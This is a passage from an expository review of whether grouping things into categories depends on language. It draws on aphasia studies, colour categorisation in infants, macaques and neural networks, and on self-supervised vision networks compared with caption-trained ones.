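Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. If people need words to sort things, aphasia should impair sorting. Lupyan and Mirman (2013) asked people to pick out the pictures that belonged to a category. People with aphasia had particular difficulty with categories whose members may share only one feature, such as yellow things, and less difficulty with those whose members share many, such as animals. This was especially true of people who were poor at naming pictures.

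Lupyan proposes that the word "yellow" helps people keep colour in mind and ignore shape and use. He also thinks a word changes perception as it happens. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language and Other Brain Asymmetries?* gives his example that the word "green" makes a person's visual representation of a green object more categorical. Lupyan had earlier found that healthy adults became worse at grouping by a single feature when a simultaneous task involved words, but not when it involved visual locations.

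Benn, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, tried to repeat the aphasia result. In their first study, 11 people with aphasia were right about 95 per cent of the time for both sorts of category. Some of them had only mild naming problems, so the researchers then tested five men who could name no more than 11 of 60 drawings. As a group, these men showed the pattern Lupyan predicted, scoring 90 per cent on categories with many shared features and 87 per cent on single-feature ones. The 30 people in the comparison groups did about equally well on both.

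But two of the five seemed to sort normally. One could name only one of 60 drawings, yet he scored 96 and 95 per cent on the two kinds of category. The other could name four and scored 96 and 91 per cent. Benn and colleagues count both as normal because neither differed significantly from the comparison groups. However, the second man's 91 per cent, on single-feature categories, was lower than anyone in those groups scored on them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first man, though one clear case is enough to show that a person who can produce almost no names can still sort by a single feature.

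Benn and colleagues also scanned 14 healthy adults. They located each person's language areas by finding where the brain responded more to sentences than to lists of invented words. When the participants sorted pictures, these areas responded no more than they did to invented words, and about equally for single-feature categories and others. A neighbouring network, active in many demanding tasks, responded more strongly to sorting, and slightly more to single-feature categories than to others. A stroke that damages the language areas often damages this network too, which could explain why poor naming and poor sorting tend to occur together.

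The scans are good evidence that adults do not rely heavily on the language areas to sort pictures, although a study of 14 people could miss a small contribution. They are weaker evidence that the neighbouring network causes the difficulty, because they show only that it is active. Benn and colleagues accept that words may influence categories through other parts of the brain once a person has learned them.

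Colour is a similar case. Neuroscience News' *Human perception of colors does not rely entirely on language* describes a study by Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues of RDS, a patient whose stroke had disconnected colour areas of the brain from the language system. RDS had trouble naming colours but was much less impaired at grouping them.

People with aphasia may still have trouble with categories that have little to do with appearance. Benn and colleagues cite a study by Langland-Hassan and others in which people with aphasia were slower and less accurate with abstract categories, such as one that linked a weather forecaster with a fortune-teller because both predict things. Words may therefore matter more for the kind of grouping the third test requires than for grouping yellow things or animals. Benn and colleagues mention this possibility, but their experiments did not test it.

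### Losing language and never having it

Unlike pigeons, all of these adults had some language. The five men in the second study had great difficulty finding words, but they understood enough to follow spoken instructions. An experimenter gave them each category in words, reading aloud requests such as "please find objects that hold water". Benn and colleagues suggest showing a few examples instead, which would remove the words from the task.

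The adults with aphasia had still learned words for colours, animals and tools as children and used them for decades before their brain damage. If words had taught them where one category ends and another begins, they could have kept the categories after losing the words. Gauker's hypothesis is about how people acquire concepts, so it does not predict that people lose a concept whenever they can no longer say its name. The aphasia results are more direct evidence against the idea that adults need to recall a word each time they sort.

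Reasoning about other people's minds shows why the two questions can have different answers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews evidence that this ability survives severe aphasia, as do arithmetic and algebra. It also describes deaf people in Nicaragua who, as children, learned only the early form of a new sign language that pupils at a school were creating. As adults, they do worse on tasks that require them to recognise that someone else has a false belief. An adult who has lost language can thus keep an ability that may have needed language to develop.

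## Colour categories in infants, monkeys and networks

The stroke patient RDS could still group colours, but had learned their names long before the stroke. Researchers have tested infants, monkeys and neural networks to find out whether colour categories can form without names. The results also bear on Matthen's claim that perception already contains a concept of green. If he is right, infants who know no colour words should divide colours much as adults do.

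The light of a rainbow changes smoothly, but people see bands. Psychologists call colour perception categorical when two colours from different categories are easier to tell apart than two equally distant colours from the same category. Whether perception counts as categorical therefore depends on how the distance between colours is defined.

### Equal steps on an uneven scale

Equal steps of wavelength do not look equally large. Suppose an experimenter chooses two greens and a blue, spaced at equal steps of wavelength, and an infant notices a change from the second green to the blue but not a change from one green to the other. The infant may have a border between green and blue, or may notice the blue only because that step looks larger.

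In 1976, Bornstein and others tested four-month-olds with colours spaced by wavelength. The infants responded to changes that crossed the borders between blue and green, green and yellow, and yellow and red, but generally not to changes within these colours. Later experiments found the same pattern using scales designed to match how different colours look to adults. Franklin (2013), in *Infant Color Categories*, argues from this that an uneven scale cannot explain the infants' responses. However, scales based on adult vision may be uneven for infants. Franklin also says that some of the changes Bornstein's infants ignored were about 20 times larger than the smallest difference a four-month-old can see, so the infants were not simply blind to them.

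### Five groups of hues at four to six months

In *Biological origins of color categorization*, Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017) mapped infants' responses around the whole colour circle. Skelton and Franklin (2019) describe the method in *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*. The experimenters tested 13 pairs drawn from 14 hues of the same lightness, with different infants for each pair. Each infant, aged four to six months, saw two identical squares of one hue for eight trials and then a new hue. As in Quinn's experiments, the experimenters took longer looking at the new hue as a sign that the infant had noticed the change.

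The infants' responses divided the circle into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These divisions matched common ones in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, which other researchers had studied using the same set of colours. The borders also lined up with the two channels that carry colour signals from the eye to the brain. These channels compare signals from the eye's three types of colour receptor, roughly as red against green and blue against yellow. Maule and Franklin (2019) suggest in *Color categorization in infants* that the channels may create breaks in colour perception around which adults' named categories later form. Language must still have some influence, because many languages have a single word for blue and green.

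The hues differed in vividness because matching them would have made some too faint for infants. Distances on a standard colour scale did not predict which changes the infants noticed, according to a caption from the study's supplement quoted in Origins of Mind. Preferences could also have influenced the results, since an infant who likes blue may look longer at a new blue for that reason alone. When Skelton and Franklin reanalysed the first trials, they found that infants looked at one blue for 4.2 seconds on average and at a dark yellow for 2.0. According to Franklin's review, earlier studies guarded against such preferences, for example by testing pairs on both sides of a border.

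Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* concluded that babies are most likely born with these colour categories. The experiment cannot show this, because the infants had already been looking at coloured things for at least four months.

It also tested memory, because the infants had to compare the new hue with an earlier one. Other methods rely on memory less. In 2005 Franklin and others showed four-month-olds a coloured patch on a coloured background. The infants' eyes moved to the patch faster when one was blue and the other green than when both were shades of one colour. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure brain activity at five to seven months in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (2016). An area towards the side and back of the brain responded more when green alternated with blue, but not when two greens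 alternated. Here too, the experimenters had matched the colour differences on an adult scale.

### Macaques and an uneven colour circle

In *The origin of color categories* (2024), Garside, Chang and colleagues tested macaques, which see colour much as people do but have no language. On each trial, a monkey saw a coloured disc, then a blank screen for less than a second, and then four discs, one of which was exactly the same colour as the first. It got a drink only if it looked at the matching disc. The discs came in 64 hues, evenly spaced on a standard colour circle called CIELUV, and four monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

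Garside and colleagues looked for colour categories in the monkeys' mistakes. If a monkey has a category centred on orange, it should tend to mistake both reddish and yellowish oranges for colours nearer the centre. Averaged across the four monkeys, the mistakes leaned towards two points on the circle, a peach and a teal. In similar tasks, the mistakes of English-speaking adults had leaned towards four colours: pink, orange, green and blue.

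An uneven colour scale can produce the same bias. If the colours around teal look more alike than their spacing on the scale implies, a monkey shown a colour at the edge of that region will see more similar colours on the teal side, so it will make more of its mistakes there.

If a category pulls memory towards teal, the monkey should mistake an outer colour for its inner neighbour more often than the reverse, but if the colours are merely crowded, the two mistakes should be about equally common. Garside and colleagues fitted a model of each explanation to the mistakes and compared both with a model that had no bias. Lower scores in this table mean a better fit after a penalty for complexity.

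| Model | Four monkeys | One monkey | Human adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 199,397 | 97,181 | 76,563 |
| Categories | 198,005 | 96,352 | 74,864 |
| Uneven scale | 196,792 | 95,242 | 75,585 |

The uneven colour scale best explained the monkeys' shared biases, so Garside and colleagues conclude that the monkeys had no colour categories in common. Categories best explained the human data, although the scale seemed to contribute too.

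The monkey in the middle column also leaned towards pea green, and its mistakes there were lopsided in the way a category would produce. Garside and colleagues take this as a private category, which would show both that a monkey can form one without words and that their method can detect one. The evidence is thin because, even for this monkey, the uneven scale fitted the data as a whole better than categories did, so the claim depends on one part of the circle. This monkey also had a small lesion in its visual cortex, and the experimenters arranged its discs differently because of it.

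Rewarding the monkeys only for exact matches might have discouraged them from using categories. Garside and colleagues reply that the monkeys' mistakes were biased despite the rewards. But they attribute the shared biases to colours that looked alike, which rewards could not change. The pea-green bias is better evidence against the objection, though it comes from one animal.

Earlier experiments disagreed. Only one found that macaques had colour categories like those of human adults, but it spaced its colours by wavelength, and comparisons across borders were easier than those within them. This uneven spacing could explain the result. Fagot and others (2006) found a border between blue and green in people but not in baboons, though they tested only part of the colour circle. Another study found different patterns in its two monkeys, which may each have had their own categories.

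Garside and colleagues infer that shared colour categories require something like language. But monkeys and people differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of language. Female zebra finches reportedly perceive the orange-to-red range of males' beaks categorically. If the females share a border between those categories, animals may be able to share colour categories without language when the colour matters enough in their lives.

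The infant results are harder to reconcile with the monkey results. Garside and colleagues point out that infants of several months have had a good deal of exposure to their culture, but it is not obvious how that would teach them five colour categories before they know any colour words. Another possibility is that the infants' groups partly reflect the same unevenness in the colour scale. In both macaques and human adults, errors leaned away from the two ends of the blue–yellow channel, which is one of the two channels that lined up with the infants' category borders. Garside and colleagues attribute this pattern in the monkeys to the scale. Distances on a standard scale failed to predict the infants' responses, but this does not rule out the same explanation for infants, because the standard scale may itself be uneven.

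### A network that names objects

de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, borrowed their method from an experiment with pigeons. Its experimenters had trained the birds to match colours to three samples, then introduced new colours to see where the birds switched from one sample to another. When they repeated this with different samples, the birds switched at similar points.

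The network, ResNet-18, had learned to name objects in ImageNet photographs. De Vries and colleagues replaced its last layer with a new classifier and kept its other weights fixed. They trained the classifier to sort pictures of words coloured in a few narrow bands of hue, then tested it on every other hue. They repeated this many times, moving the bands slightly each time.

Suppose two bands are centred at 20 and 60 on a scale of hue. If the network represents hue as an even scale, the border between them should fall near 40, and should move to 50 if the bands move to 30 and 70. If the border stays near 40, something in the network's representation must be keeping it there.

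De Vries and colleagues counted about seven borders around the circle, most of which barely moved. The network's results overlapped 74 per cent with a simulation in which the borders were fixed and 48 per cent with one in which they moved with the bands. Ten people who did a similar matching task had borders in largely the same places as the network.

An uneven hue scale could also hold borders in place, by making hues change more abruptly at some points for the network. Brightness also varies along the scale De Vries and colleagues used, but the network still had similar borders when they varied brightness independently. They also trained the same type of network on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. It had some stable borders, but not human-like ones. The hue scale was the same for both networks, so it cannot fully explain the borders, which also depended on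 what the network had learned to do.

The network had learned to name objects from ImageNet's labels. These include no colour labels, but the object labels could have shaped the network's colour borders, because things of the same kind often share a colour. The experiment therefore shows that human-like colour borders can arise without colour words, but not that they can arise without any words.

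### Networks with and without captions

In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) compared two ImageNet networks with two versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. He trained a simple classifier on each network's representations to pick the odd colour out of four images, using random colours and no colour names. In the test, two images had the same colour, say a turquoise, and the other two were a typical blue and a typical green. If the classifier picked the green as the odd one out, Akbarinia counted the turquoise as blue. He repeated this for every pair of eight typical colours and compared the results with the names people give to 209 colour samples.

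| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Nearest typical colour by pixel values | 68% |
| ImageNet networks | up to 76% |
| CLIP, image part only | up to 89% |
| CLIP, with colour words | up to 95% |

Akbarinia concludes that vision accounts for about 80 per cent of human colour categories and language for the rest. The first row makes this division doubtful, because measuring the distance between pixel values alone gave 68 per cent. He replies that when he counted only confident answers, this method did far worse but the networks did not. CLIP also learned from different pictures, so its advantage may not come entirely from the captions.

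The test also supplies much of the category structure, because it provides eight typical colours and assigns every sample to one of them, much as the nearest-centre rule assigned every card to a cluster. The networks' graded representations of the samples, before this forced choice, agreed better across networks than the final categories did. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) likewise notes that Akbarinia's method reduces perception to a few discrete colour names, and it measures agreement with human categories after removing what colour distance alone explains.

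In a second experiment, Akbarinia tested 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs but for different tasks. Their best agreement with people ranged from 16 to 82 per cent. Networks that learned to classify objects or scenes did well, while those that learned to copy an image or remove noise from it stayed near chance. Networks that learned about three-dimensional layout, for example by estimating depth, had moderately human-like categories. Depth estimation involves no names, so these networks are better evidence that colour groupings can arise without labels than ImageNet networks are.

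In the conference abstract *Alignment and Refinement*, Gokan and Shapiro (2026) similarly compare 21 networks. Networks trained with language quickly converged on similar colour categories, but language only strengthened distinctions that were already present without it. This fits Garside's view that language matters most for making categories shared. Gokan and Shapiro used the CIELUV circle, which Garside found to be uneven, but the unevenness affects networks with and without language alike.

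### Block's argument from infants

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), the philosopher Ned Block uses infants' responses to colour to argue that a creature can perceive a category without having a concept of it. By concepts he means the representations a mind uses to reason, infer and plan. His argument has two premises:

1. Infants perceive colour categories from about four months, because they are more sensitive to differences across a border than to differences within one.
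2. Until about 11 months, infants do not normally use colour to form expectations about objects, so they are not applying colour concepts.

For the second premise, Block relies on experiments in which objects pass behind screens. Wilcox (1999) showed infants an object going behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects, then an object coming out the other side. At 7.5 months, infants looked longer if the object's shape had changed, but they did not respond to a change of colour alone until 11.5 months. In an experiment by Tremoulet and others (2000), 12-month-olds used shape but not colour to work out which objects should be behind a screen.

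If Block is right, colour categories fall between the two things this inquiry has tried to separate, degrees of resemblance and categories available for thought. Perception would mark some shades as belonging together, but thought could not use those categories. His argument also threatens the view that perceiving an exact shade needs no concept but perceiving a category such as green does. In *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, the philosopher Green argues that neither of Block's premises is secure.

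### Magnets instead of categories

Green distinguishes being sensitive to a category from representing it. This resembles Quilty-Dunn's contrast between a sentence and a picture. The word "green" represents greenness without specifying a shade, while a photograph of grass can show greenness only by showing an exact shade. Block's argument requires infants to have a representation that, like the word, stays the same across shades of green.

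Green argues that the looking-time experiments cannot establish this, because the categories may arise in memory. The faster eye movements are better evidence, but he offers another explanation for them, the perceptual magnet hypothesis. The light that reaches the eye depends on both a surface's colour and the illumination, so the visual system has to estimate the colour. If it treats focal shades as more likely than others, its estimates will be pulled towards them.

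For example, place a focal green at 0 and a focal blue at 10, and suppose that every shade looks a fifth of the way closer to the nearer of the two than it really is. Shades at 2, 4, 6 and 8 will then look as if they were at 1.6, 3.2, 6.8 and 8.4. The real steps are all 2, but the apparent ones are 1.6, 3.6 and 1.6. The step from green to blue looks more than twice as large as the others, although nothing in the system represents green or blue as such. (In a more realistic version, the two pulls would blend near the middle, so there would be no exact switching point.)

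Bae and others (2015) found that adults' colour matches were biased towards the best examples of named colours. People matched a coloured square to a colour wheel, and the bias appeared even while the square was in view. It was stronger when they had to remember the square. Bae and colleagues could not rule out an explanation without explicit categories.

The magnet hypothesis may also explain the monkey results, because Garside's category model detects a pull towards a point, which a magnet would produce. The pea-green bias may therefore show only that one shade attracted the monkey's choices, not that the monkey had a category with a boundary.

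### Do infants use colour after all?

Green also objects that infants may apply colour concepts without being surprised by every change of colour. Things often seem to change colour when they move from sunlight into shade, so an infant may notice such a change and ignore it.

Infants respond to colour in some experiments. Wilcox and Chapa (2004) showed seven-and-a-half-month-olds someone pouring salt with a red container and pounding a peg with a green one. Afterwards, the infants looked longer when a red ball went behind a narrow screen and a green one came out. Block replies that the demonstration may have led them to notice colour for the first time. Green thinks the demonstration is more likely to have reminded them to use concepts they already had than to have given them new ones in a few minutes.

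Kaldy and Blaser (2009) first measured which changes of shape and colour attracted nine-month-olds' attention equally well, then made these changes behind a screen. The infants looked longer after both changes, and their response to the colour change lasted for more trials. Earlier experiments may therefore have paired a striking change of shape with a less noticeable change of colour.

This weakens Block's second premise but does not show that infants have colour concepts. Kaldy and Blaser's infants saw a yellow object replaced by a redder one, and could have responded by remembering the exact shade. *Visual stimulus structure, visual system neural activity, and visual behavior* reports that infants look longer at objects in their typical colours, but memory for exact shades could explain this too. Green assumes for the sake of argument that infants' expectations are conceptual, because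 Block's argument needs that assumption too.

### Experiments that could decide

Experimenters could distinguish categories from magnets by testing many closely spaced shades while they are in view. If perception labels each shade green or blue, only pairs that straddle the border should look further apart. If focal shades instead act as magnets, smoothly pulling nearby shades toward them, the whole region around the border should be stretched, so two greens close to blue should also look further apart than two greens near the focal shade. Errors in perception would blur this difference, so the test would need many trials. Infants sit through few, so monkeys may be better subjects for a first attempt.

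To test Block's second premise, experimenters could extend Kaldy and Blaser's method by replacing a hidden green object with one that is either a different shade of green or blue, after matching the two changes for how well they attract attention. Infants who remember only the shade should respond equally to both. If they respond more to the blue, they are using the category to form expectations, which is the kind of use Block requires of a concept. His argument would succeed only if infants of the same age showed a true category border while the colours were in view but ignored it when the object was hidden.

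## Image networks trained without words

Several of the networks with human-like colour borders had learned from object names or captions. Self-supervised networks are trained without either, so they are a better test of whether groups that match human categories can form without words. The autoencoder that reproduced infants' looking times was a small self-supervised network, but it received only ten measurements that people had chosen, whereas modern networks start from the pixels of photographs.

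### Learning from two views of one photograph

To train a network on altered copies of photographs, the training program repeats these steps millions of times:

1. It takes a photograph, say of a beagle on a lawn, and makes two altered views. One might show the head in faded colours, and the other the dog's back and some grass.
2. The network turns each view into a list of numbers.
3. The program adjusts the network's weights to make the two lists more alike.

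With only these steps, the network could succeed by producing the same list for every photograph, which engineers call collapse. Contrastive training prevents this by comparing the first view with views of other photographs as well as with its partner:

error = −ln(e^(*s*/*t*) ÷ sum of e^(similarity/*t*) over all the views compared)

Here *s* is the similarity between the first view and its partner, and *t* sets how much differences in similarity count. Suppose *t* is 0.2 and the program compares the first view with its partner and three other views. A collapsed network gives all four a similarity of 1, so the fraction is 1/4 and the error is 1.39. A network that gives the partner a similarity of 1 and the other three 0 has an error of 0.02.

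DINO, a method that Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, prevents collapse without comparing photographs directly. It uses two copies of the network, the student and the teacher. Each copy scores a view on a long list of unnamed slots, and a formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The program adjusts the student so that its shares for one view match the teacher's for the other. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

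Before the comparison, the program subtracts the average of the teacher's recent scores from its new scores. If every photograph scored (5, 1, 1) on three slots, the average would also be (5, 1, 1). Subtracting it would leave (0, 0, 0), so the first slot could not score highest for every photograph. The program then exaggerates any remaining differences, so that a slot scoring 0.2 above the others can receive a 99 per cent share. This stops the teacher from spreading its shares evenly over all the slots.

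### Why photographs of dogs end up together

Contrastive training never indicates that photographs of two different beagles belong together, and it even pushes their representations apart. The representations can still end up close because the network calculates them from what each view looks like. Close-ups of the two beagles' heads look alike, so they get similar representations. Training also pulls together views from the same photograph, so the first head moves towards the first dog's back, and the second head towards the second dog's tail. Since the heads stay close to each other, the back and the tail move into the same region. Over many photographs, such links can connect dogs that share no similar views, while few views link a dog to a ship.

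Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, measured how tight such clusters are. The network was a small version of DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also learns without captions, and the photographs showed frogs, horses and ships. On average, two frogs were 0.70 apart in the network's similarity space, two horses 0.57 and two ships 0.63. Photographs from different categories were about 0.90 apart. A common measure of clustering compares *a*, an image's average distance from others in its category, with *b*, its average distance from the nearest other category:

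score = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

For a typical frog, this gives (0.90 − 0.70) ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22. The average over all the images was 0.28, and perfectly tight clusters would score 1. The photographs were only 32 pixels wide, which may have loosened the clusters. Even so, the categories looked more like regions where images lay somewhat closer together than like separate groups. To calculate the score, Vera had to know which photographs showed frogs.

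### What one child saw

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks on video from cameras that three young children had worn on their heads, because infants don't learn from web photographs. They reported that high-level visual categories emerged. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, tried newer methods, of which DINO worked best. The children were between 6 and 31 months old and usually recorded an hour or two a week. The video totaled 472 hours, 194 of them from one child.

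Orhan and Lake tested the networks with their weights fixed, reading categories from their representations mostly by training a simple classifier. The nine tests included recognising objects, recognising places, and marking where objects were in a picture. This table gives each network's average score as a percentage of the score of a DINO network trained on all of ImageNet, also without category names.

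| Training images | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| Video from all three children | 70.2% |
| Video from one child | 69.7% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| 200 hours of video from adults' head cameras | 65.6% |
| None | 18.6% |

The networks pass the first of the five tests, which is transfer to new instances, with help from a classifier trained on labelled examples. The adults' video worked nearly as well as the children's, so the result doesn't depend on anything special about how children look at things.

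Orhan and Lake also averaged the representations of all the test images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and plotted the averages on a flat map. Kinds of dogs, birds, vehicles and clothing tended to form groups, which were weak or absent in an untrained network. Because the images were averaged using ImageNet's category labels, the map shows that categories with related meanings lie near one another, but not that the network separates any category from the rest.

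Finding an image's nearest neighbours requires no names. When Orhan and Lake searched for the images closest to a picture of an elephant, the mistakes were mostly dogs, primates and other mammals. The neighbours of a thatched roof included rolls of hay. The hay suggests that the network grouped images by texture and outline, which also explains many of its successes, since mammals share fur and four legs.

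The child-trained network was also more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on ImageNet. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network must see objects against many backgrounds before it can ignore the backgrounds. Framing may matter too, because photographers usually put an object in the middle. Two crops of a photograph are therefore likely to show parts of the same thing, whereas two crops of a child's view might show a toy and a carpet.

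Orhan and Lake conclude that children may not need an innate tendency to group objects by kind. The networks make this more plausible by showing that much of the structure is available in what a child sees, but they do not show that a child's brain extracts it in the same way. The training procedure is biologically implausible, so the networks' success could be misleading. However, children also have advantages over the networks, since they see roughly a hundred times more than the cameras recorded and can touch things and choose where to look.

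### Adding speech to the video

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added the words that one of these children heard. They paired 600,000 frames from 61 hours of video with 37,500 transcribed utterances. The training was contrastive, but each matching pair was now a frame and an utterance from about the same time. In the test, the network received a word, such as "ball", and had to pick the matching picture from four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

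The network chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time for 22 concepts from the child's surroundings. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7 per cent. When they instead fixed the image part of the network at random weights, accuracy was 38.0 per cent. The network therefore needed both the match between speech and frames and a well-organised visual space.

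Much of that organisation could come from images alone. Vong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations of an image network that had learned from the video without speech. With thousands of labelled frames, the classifier reached 81.6 per cent accuracy, so the representations already contained information that distinguished the concepts before the network had encountered any words.

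Words did link things that looked different. The word "stairs" matched separate image clusters of indoor and outdoor stairs, and "puzzle" matched alphabet and animal puzzles. But the network did poorly on "hand" and "toy", whose pictures varied more than those of cars or cribs. It also transferred poorly to pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, where it was right only 34.7 per cent of the time across 64 concepts.

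### Two billion images with and without captions

The child-video networks are small, and larger ones might gain more from words. Xie and Alanwar write that visual representations trained without language now match those trained with it. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, tested this by training both types of network on the same two billion web images. Earlier comparisons had usually used different images, and more of them, for the caption-trained networks.

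The image-only networks were trained with the DINOv2 method, and the networks that also saw captions with the CLIP method. The main measure was a set of 16 tests with questions about pictures. An image network cannot answer questions, so each was connected to the same language model, which was trained to use the image network's output. With 2 billion adjustable weights, the caption-trained network averaged 53.0 and the image-only one 50.8. The caption-trained networks largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion weights, while the image-only networks kept improving and overtook them at 5 billion.

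This table compares Fan and colleagues' best image-only network, Web-DINO, with leading caption-trained networks at the same image resolution. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts ImageNet categories from each network's representations.

| Network | Captions | Images seen in training | Questions about pictures | ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | No | 8.0 billion | 55.2 | 86.5% |
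| MetaCLIP | Yes | 12.8 billion | 54.8 | 86.4% |
| SigLIP | Yes | 45.0 billion | 55.4 | 86.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 45.0 billion | 56.3 | 87.5% |

The image counts include repeats. The ImageNet column is better evidence about grouping without words, because answering the questions also depends on a language model that learned from text. Captions seem to help smaller networks. The image-only network, Web-DINO, matched the SigLIP networks with fewer images but needed to be far larger, with 7 billion weights compared with about 400 million.

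### Words in the choice of images

Web-DINO was trained without captions, but captions helped determine which images it saw. The images came from the MetaCLIP collection. Xu and colleagues built the collection by keeping web images whose captions matched entries in a long list of words and phrases, drawn mainly from WordNet and Wikipedia, and limiting how many images the most common entries could supply. English words therefore influenced how often each kind of thing appeared in the training images.

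Fan and colleagues estimated that 50.3 per cent of the images also contained writing, for example on signs, labels or diagrams. When they trained a network only on the 1.3 per cent that showed charts, tables or documents, its score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4. A caption-trained network of the same size scored 36.1. Networks trained only on images can evidently learn a good deal from the writing in them.

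As Web-DINO was trained on more images, its similarity space also came to resemble those of language models more closely, although they had not been trained together. One possible explanation is that things that look alike often appear in similar sentences, but the network could also have learned part of this structure from words printed in the images. Training it only on images without writing would help to separate the two explanations.

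ImageNet has a similar problem even when the training program ignores its category names, because people collected the photographs by searching for those names. The children's video depends less on such choices, and the clusters in it suggest that groups can form without anyone selecting images by name. Language still had some influence on the video, because the children's parents talked to them, pointed things out and gave them toys and picture books. A network trained on video from a camera worn by a wild animal would avoid most of that influence.

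### Missing broader categories

People group a dog with a fish when the alternative is a chair, although dogs and fish look little alike. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks do the same. People saw three images at a time and picked the odd one out. A network's pick was the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Guessing would match people's answers a third of the time.

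| Images shown | Networks' agreement with people | People's agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% |
| Three items from one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category and one from another | 70–94% | 89% |

The networks did worst with broadly different categories. One network placed images of lizards near images of plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A lack of words does not explain this, because that network had learned from category names and still had the lowest score for broad categories, 36 per cent. DINOv2, which had learned from images alone, had the highest, 57 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models, which had learned from both text and images, did about as well as the better image networks or slightly better.

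The gap between DINOv2's 57 per cent and people's 62 per cent understates how much the network missed, because people's disagreements with one another lower their figure, while Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the networks with the majority answer. After they retrained DINOv2 to imitate human judgments, its agreement with the majority rose to 69 per cent, so the original network had missed predictable patterns in those judgments worth at least 11 percentage points.

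The retraining began with a network whose similarity space came close to human judgments once Muttenthaler and colleagues had simply stretched and rotated it. This suggests that the network already contained much of the information about broad categories, but that this information had little effect on the distances between images. The judgments used to correct those distances came from people who speak, so the retrained networks are not evidence that broad categories can form without words.

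In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties behind such choices. They analysed 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgments and 20 million simulated ones from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet with category names. About 70 dimensions captured most of the similarities in each case. Two raters judged that people's dimensions mostly concerned what things are, such as food, while more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as roundness, or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. Training with category names was evidently not enough to make VGG-16 weight these properties as people do.

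Mandler traces infants' broad category of animals to the way animals move. The networks described here learned from still images or, when trained on children's video, from one frame at a time, so they had no information about movement. Training networks on moving scenes would be a fairer test of whether such a category can form without words.

The high scores in the last row of the table are also weaker evidence of category borders than they seem. A network can find the odd one out using only what Gauker calls a similarity judgment, which doesn't require a category border.

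### Children and networks learning the same objects

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, compared what children and networks learn easily. They showed pairs of invented objects with names such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. A child saw six pairs, and the experimenter named the objects in one, three or all six of them. The child then had to pick out the modis from 12 new objects. The researchers trained an image network on the same pairs.

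These are the proportions correct when the experimenter named one pair and the objects in each pair were otherwise easy to compare:

| Defining feature | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 |

When Qiu and Leong made the pairs harder to compare by varying other features, children still learned shape fairly well but struggled with size. The network learned size perfectly but remained poor at shape. When the pairs were easy to compare, naming all six raised the network's score for shape from 0.53 to 0.80.

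This contrast may not come from a difference between learning with and without words. The network was supervised on both kinds of pairs, receiving labels for the named ones and a signal of whether the two objects belonged to the same category for the others. The children heard only "Look at these!" for unnamed pairs, but they had years of experience with objects and nouns, and nouns usually group things by shape. Qiu and Leong describe the children's score as the number of category members, out of six, that a child identified. A child who called everything a modi would get full marks, so the children's perfect scores may overstate how well they knew what to exclude.

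### One word for things that look different

Vera directly tested whether a network's categories can extend beyond images it represents as similar. He kept DINOv2's weights fixed and taught simple learning programs nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "mimsy". Each program received five example images for each of three words, then had to choose the right word for new images. One program averaged DINOv2's representations of each word's five examples and gave each new image the word with the nearest average.

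| What each word covered | Correct |
|---|---|
| One kind of thing | 94% |
| Two kinds close together in the similarity space | 85% |
| Two kinds at a middling distance | 65% |
| Two kinds far apart | 53% |

Vera writes that the last group approaches chance, but chance was 33 per cent, so the program had learned something about even these words.

Averaging can be at most part of the reason that words for two dissimilar kinds were harder to learn, because a program that stored the separate examples did no better. Averaging suits such words poorly because the average may fall among other things. If frogs lie at 0 and ships at 10, their average is 5, where there might be horses. The words may also have been harder to learn because similar things had different names. If one word covers cats and ships and another covers dogs and trucks, mistaking a cat for a dog leads to the wrong word, but the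 mistake does no harm if cats and dogs share a word.

Kinds that lie close together in the space also tend to be related in meaning, so Vera ran a second experiment to separate closeness from relatedness. It used 100 pairs of categories and measured how related each pair was by the categories' positions in WordNet. This time, only one of the three words covered two kinds.

| | Related in meaning | Unrelated in meaning |
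|---|---|---|
| Close in the similarity space | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Far apart in the similarity space | 82.4% | 82.2% |

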